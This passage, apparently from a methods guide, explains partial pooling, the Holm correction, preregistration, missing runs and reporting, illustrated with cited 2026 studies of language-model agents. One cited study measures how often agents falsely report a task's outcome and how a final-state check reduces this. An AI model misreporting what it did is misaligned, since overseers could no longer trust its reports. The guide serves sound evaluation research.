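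The formula also assumes that, before seeing the data, researchers had no reason to expect any particular condition to differ from the others. That is plausible for ten paraphrases of a prompt, but it is a poor assumption for right and wrong first answers, where researchers have good reason to expect opposite effects. In the original re-check example, the effects of +20 and −20 points have standard errors of about 4, so the fraction is 0.98 and partial pooling would barely move them. With only ten items in each condition, the standard errors would be about 13 and the fraction about 0.8. Partial pooling would then pull the estimates to roughly +16 and −16, towards a common mean of zero that describes neither condition.

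## How should conditions and comparisons be fixed and reported?

Researchers who have already seen their results can still choose whether to pool conditions, how to weight them and how to handle missing runs. Each option usually has a reasonable defense, so even researchers who don't mean to mislead anyone will tend to prefer the one that gives the clearer finding. *Preregistration* limits this freedom. Before seeing the data, researchers make a dated record of the comparisons they will report and the rules they will use to analyze them.

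### Choosing which pairs to compare

Any two conditions can serve as the arms of a comparison, so an evaluation with $k$ conditions offers $k(k-1)/2$ possible pairs. Crayton's study of invented films used six prompts, which makes 15 pairs. If none of the prompts really differ, 15 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 have this chance of giving at least one false positive:

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

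The 15 pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in five of them. A prompt that scores low by chance will look worse than several others. For six equally noisy conditions, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37%.

Choosing the pair after seeing the results also inflates the effect. If true accuracy were 70% under all six prompts and each prompt were tested on its own 100 items, the highest-scoring prompt would beat the lowest-scoring one by about 12 points on average, while the difference between two prompts chosen in advance would average zero.

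The comparison also needs the right baseline. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a record of ten fruitless searches keeps an AI agent on the same unproductive path. Qwen3-Next switched to a better search strategy in every task without such a record, but in only 23.5% of tasks with it. Part of this 76.5-point drop could come from having any long history to read, so the main comparison was with a record of neutral searches of similar length. The model switched in 87% of tasks with the neutral record, which leaves a 63.5-point drop specific to the fruitless searches.

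### The Holm correction

Naming three comparisons instead of 15 reduces the chance of a false positive but doesn't bring it down to 5%. The Bonferroni correction would, but the Holm correction gives the same protection and detects at least as many real effects. For $m$ tests, the steps are:

1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$.
3. If it passes, compare the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, the one after that with $0.05/(m-2)$, and so on.
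4. Stop at the first *p*-value that fails. Neither that result nor any with a larger *p*-value is significant.

Suppose a study names three contrasts:

| Contrast | *p*-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| B | 0.024 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Significant |
| C | 0.060 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | Not significant |

The Bonferroni correction would compare all three *p*-values with 0.0167 and accept only A. If A's *p*-value had been 0.020, the Holm procedure would have stopped at the first step and rejected all three comparisons, including B. If the researchers had tested all 15 pairs, the first threshold would have been 0.0033, and A would have failed.

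The correction works whether or not the tests are independent. Suppose that $m_0$ of the $m$ effects are really zero. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least $m_0$ tests remain, including that one, so the threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ *p*-values to fall below $0.05/m_0$. Each has at most a $0.05/m_0$ chance of doing so, so the chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most 0.05.

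### A plan for the re-check example

A short plan for the re-check evaluation might contain these instructions:

- Save the model's first answers, then draw 100 wrong and 100 right ones at random. Continue both arms from the same saved answers.
- Compare the share of correct final answers with and without the instruction, once for wrong first answers and once for right ones. Use a two-sided paired test for each, and apply the Holm correction to the two results.
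- Calculate a pooled effect with equal weights, because users of the product object about equally often to right and wrong answers. Report its interval, but do not test it.
- Count a response with no final answer as wrong, because the user gets nothing from it. Rerun only technical failures, such as a lost connection. Report how many responses are missing in each arm, and how far the effect would move if all of them had been right.
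- Have a person label both responses to 50 random items in each condition, without knowing which arm they came from. Report the difference between the effects that the scorer's labels and the person's labels give.

The plan should also state what each outcome would mean:

| Wrong first answers | Right first answers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | The instruction improves final answers in both conditions. |
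| Gain | Loss | The model gives up more answers, right or wrong. The pooled effect determines whether the instruction is worth using. |
| Loss | Gain | The model keeps more answers, right or wrong. The pooled effect again decides. |
| Loss | Loss | The instruction does harm. |
| Clear effect in one condition only | | Report that effect and the largest gain and loss that the other interval allows. Do not claim that the effects differ without testing the difference. |
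| No clear effect in either | | The test is inconclusive. Report which effects the intervals rule out. |

Inconclusive results are fairly likely. If the instruction changes the outcome on 30 of the 100 items in a condition, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 16 points at the stricter Holm threshold. The audit is also imprecise if the scorer is as inconsistent as Crayton's. Auditing 50 items would then show how much the scorer distorts an effect only to within about 14 points, which is enough to support a 20-point effect but not a 10-point one.

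Suppose the results are the same as in the cancellation example, and five responses with the instruction run out of space before giving an answer:

| Condition | Runs | Missing (without, with) | Correct without | Correct with | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 200 | 0, 4 | 30% | 50% | +20 (+12 to +28) |
| First answer right | 200 | 0, 1 | 90% | 70% | −20 (−28 to −12) |
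| Pooled, equal weights | 400 | 0, 5 | 60% | 60% | 0 (−6 to +6) |

The two per-condition effects are significant after the Holm correction, so the second row of the outcome table applies, and the pooled effect gives no reason to use the instruction. If all the missing responses had been correct, the per-condition effects would have been +24 and −19 points and the pooled effect +2.5 points, which would not change the conclusion. Reporting the pooled effect of zero last lets readers see the two opposite effects first.

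### Setting the direction of each measure

A positive effect means better accuracy but a worse error rate, so a study with several measures should decide in advance which direction counts as an improvement. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), every positive value favors the same arm.

The study tested whether AI agents use software tools more reliably when the tools give them more information. For example, a server may carry out an agent's order while its reply gets lost. An agent that sees only a timeout can't tell whether sending the order again would duplicate it. Wang kept the task, the starting state, the failure and the model the same, and changed only the interface between the agent and its tools. The experiment used three models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven named contrasts:

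| Feature of the interface | Measure | Matched pairs | Improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions supplied only when needed | Tokens of tool description | 72 | 4,013 fewer (1,976 to 6,231) |
| Tool descriptions supplied only when needed | Relevant tools found | 72 | 1.4 points more (0.0 to 4.2) |
| Interrupted tasks can resume | Recovery after an interruption | 72 | 100 points more (100 to 100) |
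| Progress stored outside the running program | Recovery after the program loses its state | 72 | 100 points more (100 to 100) |
| Protection against repeating an action | Duplicate actions | 72 | 56.9 points fewer (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Protection against outdated or unauthorized changes | Unsafe changes | 72 | 50.0 points fewer (30.6 to 68.1) |
| Check of the final state | False reports of the outcome | 144 | 27.8 points fewer (18.1 to 37.5) |

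The seven figures share a direction, but they aren't suitable for averaging because some, such as tokens and duplicate actions, have different units. Wang deliberately gives no single score. The misinformation meta-analysis went wrong by averaging measures that should not have been combined.

Wang used the second measure to test whether supplying fewer tool descriptions makes relevant tools harder to find. The whole interval lay above −10 points, the margin Wang had set in advance, so Wang concluded that any loss was smaller than 10 points. This supports a claim of no serious harm much better than a nonsignificant difference would.

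All seven contrasts have the same *p*-value after the Holm correction, 0.0007, probably because the test compared the results with 10,000 random rearrangements. The smallest *p*-value it could give was therefore about 0.0001, which the first Holm step multiplies by seven. This makes the effects and intervals more informative than the *p*-values, although an interval of 100 to 100 means only that every pair gave the same result.

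Wang also recalculated the pooled effects with each model left out in turn, to see whether one model produced them. The two recovery effects stayed at 100 points every time. The final-state check reduced false reports by 35.4 points with Qwen and 47.9 with DeepSeek, but had no effect with GPT, which already reported outcomes cautiously. Leaving out Qwen, DeepSeek or GPT gives average reductions of about 24, 18 and 42 points. All three are positive, so they would not reveal that the final-state check had no effect with one of the models. Leaving out one model at a time can show that a finding depends on a single model, but separate results are still needed to show whether it holds for each.

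### Deciding what to do about missing runs

Xiao and Yu tested ten models on invented search tasks and compared two conditions only on tasks that gave a usable result in both. In one experiment, a search tool returned the same first page of results with the document supporting a wrong answer either before or after the one supporting the right answer. They measured the effect as the increase in wrong answers when the misleading document came first.

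Xiao and Yu calculated how far each effect could move if the missing runs had all gone one way or the other. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 197 of the 200 tasks were complete, and its effect of 21.3 points could have been anywhere from 20.0 to 21.5. For Claude Fable 5, only 135 were complete. Its effect was 9.6 points, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 16.7, which on its own would suggest a real effect. But the missing runs could have put it anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5, so even its direction is unknown.

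Xiao and Yu also fixed their standards of evidence before the main runs. An effect counted only if its 95% interval excluded zero and a paired test was significant after the Holm correction. In one comparison, they described the same earlier work either as the model's own or as someone else's. For Qwen3-Next, the difference in switching was −8.0 points, with an interval of −15.6 to −0.3. The interval excludes zero, but the paired test gave *p* = 0.056 even before correction, so they did not count the effect.

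They were equally strict about claims of no effect, which required the 90% interval to lie within 5 points of zero. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 5's interval for lost accuracy ran from −5.05 to +1.00. This extended 0.05 points beyond the margin, so they did not claim equivalence. Researchers who chose a margin after seeing this result could easily have picked 6 points and claimed it.

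### Deciding from paired results

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, examined whether small language models repair a failed program better when they receive information about the error. The prompt might help for another reason, such as its layout, so the design included placebos. Each arm had four attempts at each of 40 difficult programming tasks. The main arm received error information chosen by a program that kept learning during the experiment. The other arms used:

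- the same program without further learning
- a prompt with the same layout but no error facts
- error facts from a different task

The plan compared the main arm with each of the three others. For each comparison, İşcan counted the tasks solved in only one of the two arms. The main arm had to solve at least five more tasks than each placebo and at least three more than the program that did not keep learning. A tie or a deficit in any comparison counted as failure. The main arm solved 10 tasks and the prompt with no error facts solved 12, so the result was a failure.

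In a second experiment, İşcan trained one model on real errors and another on mismatched errors. The first solved eight tasks, the same number as the untrained model, and the second solved ten. This experiment had its own two named contrasts and Holm correction. İşcan rejects a single pooled test across all the experiments because their tasks, models and measures differ.

A lead of five tasks can be weak evidence. If one arm wins five tasks and loses none, the one-sided *p*-value is $(1/2)^5$, or 0.031, which is above the first Holm threshold of 0.0167. If it wins 15 and loses 10, the lead is the same but the *p*-value is 0.21. İşcan based the decision on the leads and reported the *p*-values alongside them. The risk of relying on the leads was modest because a success would only have led to a second stage, which required programs to pass hidden tests as well.

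The plan also specified how to describe a disappointing result. A nonsignificant lead would count as a failure to confirm the effect, not as a refutation of it, and a tie would not count as evidence that the arms were equal. This caution is justified because the study had only 40 tasks.

### What a plan does not prevent

A dated plan does not prove that the researchers made it before they saw any results, because an evaluation may take only an afternoon and a team could run it privately first. Wang acknowledges not registering the plan publicly, as do Xiao and Yu. Wang fixed the analysis before looking at the combined results for the three models, which is a weaker safeguard than fixing it before collecting any data.

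A plan can also contain mistakes, as Dautovi and Wu (2026) found in *VeeReview*. They compared 1,454 code changes proposed by AI agents with the same number proposed by people in the same software projects. Their tool looked for four kinds of work and for evidence that someone had checked each one, such as a unit test for new program logic. A language model judged three of the kinds, and a fixed rule judged the one involving unit tests. The preregistered hypothesis was that agents would leave out the checks more often than people, but in the tool's results agents left them out less often for all four kinds, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points.

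Dautovi and Wu wrote the plan before they split one kind of work into two, so it covered only three kinds. To see whether the split mattered, they recombined the two kinds in their existing results. Agents remained ahead, by 18.5 points under a lenient rule for combining them and 10.2 under a strict one. This is reassuring, but they did not rerun the original version of the tool.

The rule for judging the hypothesis was a more serious problem, because it rejected the hypothesis only if none of the kinds showed a difference between agents and people. Every difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted, yet the rule, taken literally, did not reject the hypothesis. Dautovi and Wu call this a defect in the rule, and they reported the reversed result, as they had promised in advance. A table of outcomes that included both gains and losses would have avoided the problem.

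They also did not follow their plan at first. It specified a regression that allows for differences between software projects, followed by the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They originally used other methods and found a significant difference for changes to the interfaces between components. When they ran the planned analysis, that difference was no longer significant. In their list of deviations from the plan, they attribute this to the correction, but the *p*-value was already 0.17 before the correction, so the loss of significance came from the regression.

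The choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of method. For interface changes, agents left out the check in 61.2% of relevant cases and people in 64.5%, a small and uncertain difference. But the tool found both the work and the check 16.3 percentage points more often for agents, a clearly significant difference. The two measures can give different results because the tool put cases with unsupported claims of evidence in a separate category, and these were about twice as common for people. Dautovi and Wu had named missing checks as their main measure, so readers can tell that the larger effect is not the one the study was designed to test.

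The preregistration exposed a weakness of the tool. It required the tool to reach at least 80% agreement with human labels for every kind of work, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two human raters also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so their labels could not be used to identify which errors were the tool's. Dautovi and Wu therefore present their results as observations made with this tool, not as established differences between agents and people.

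### Plans and exploration

Researchers often don't know in advance which conditions matter, so a fixed plan may prevent them from following up what they find. For example, the comparison Dautovi and Wu consider most useful was not in their plan. Agents had a much larger advantage when a language model judged the evidence (17.0 points on average) than when the fixed rule did (6.1 points). Dautovi and Wu then adjusted for the size of the changes and how often they came with tests or a link to a reported problem. The advantage remained between 6.8 and 10.8 points for the kinds the model judged, but disappeared for the one the rule judged (−1.2 points, interval −3.9 to +2.4). This suggests that the model was responding partly to how agents present their work.

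Preregistration did not stop them from making or publishing this comparison. They labeled it exploratory, so readers know it needs an independent test. Under İşcan's rule, a researcher who finds an effect during exploration may fix the hypothesis and test it once on newly generated responses. This is often practical because new responses from a language model cost much less than new patients in a medical trial. Kwon similarly published a prediction about labeled notes and then tested it on 60 new claims.

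Kwon's version is stronger because it used new items. İşcan's rule requires only new responses, which protects against lucky runs but not against an unusual set of items.

Researchers can also change their plans, provided they record what they changed and why. In a pilot, İşcan found that one placebo prompt had removed the programming task along with the error facts. The main arm would have easily beaten this placebo, but the result would have been meaningless. İşcan corrected the placebo and recorded the original rule, the fault and the correction.

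### Long tables

A table with every condition, interval and missing run can be hard to read. Xiao and Yu had ten models and three main experiments, each with several measures. Their main table gives only the estimated effects, with significant ones in bold and a symbol beside those that missing runs could change. The intervals are in an appendix. This works well for most readers, but someone who sees only the main table can't tell a precise estimate from an imprecise one.

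Naming a few contrasts in advance keeps the main table short. Wang's table has seven rows, and the re-check example needs three. The plan should also say which results the main table will contain, because researchers who choose after seeing the results can move inconvenient ones to the appendix. For an evaluation with hundreds of combinations, such as the 216 tests in *Inter-Agent Influence*, a data file may be more useful than a printed table.

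Many people read only the abstract, which rarely has room for a table. Wang's abstract reports that checking the final state reduced false reports by 27.8 percentage points and that effect sizes varied between models. It could instead have given the three models' reductions, 35, 48 and 0 points, in about the same space.
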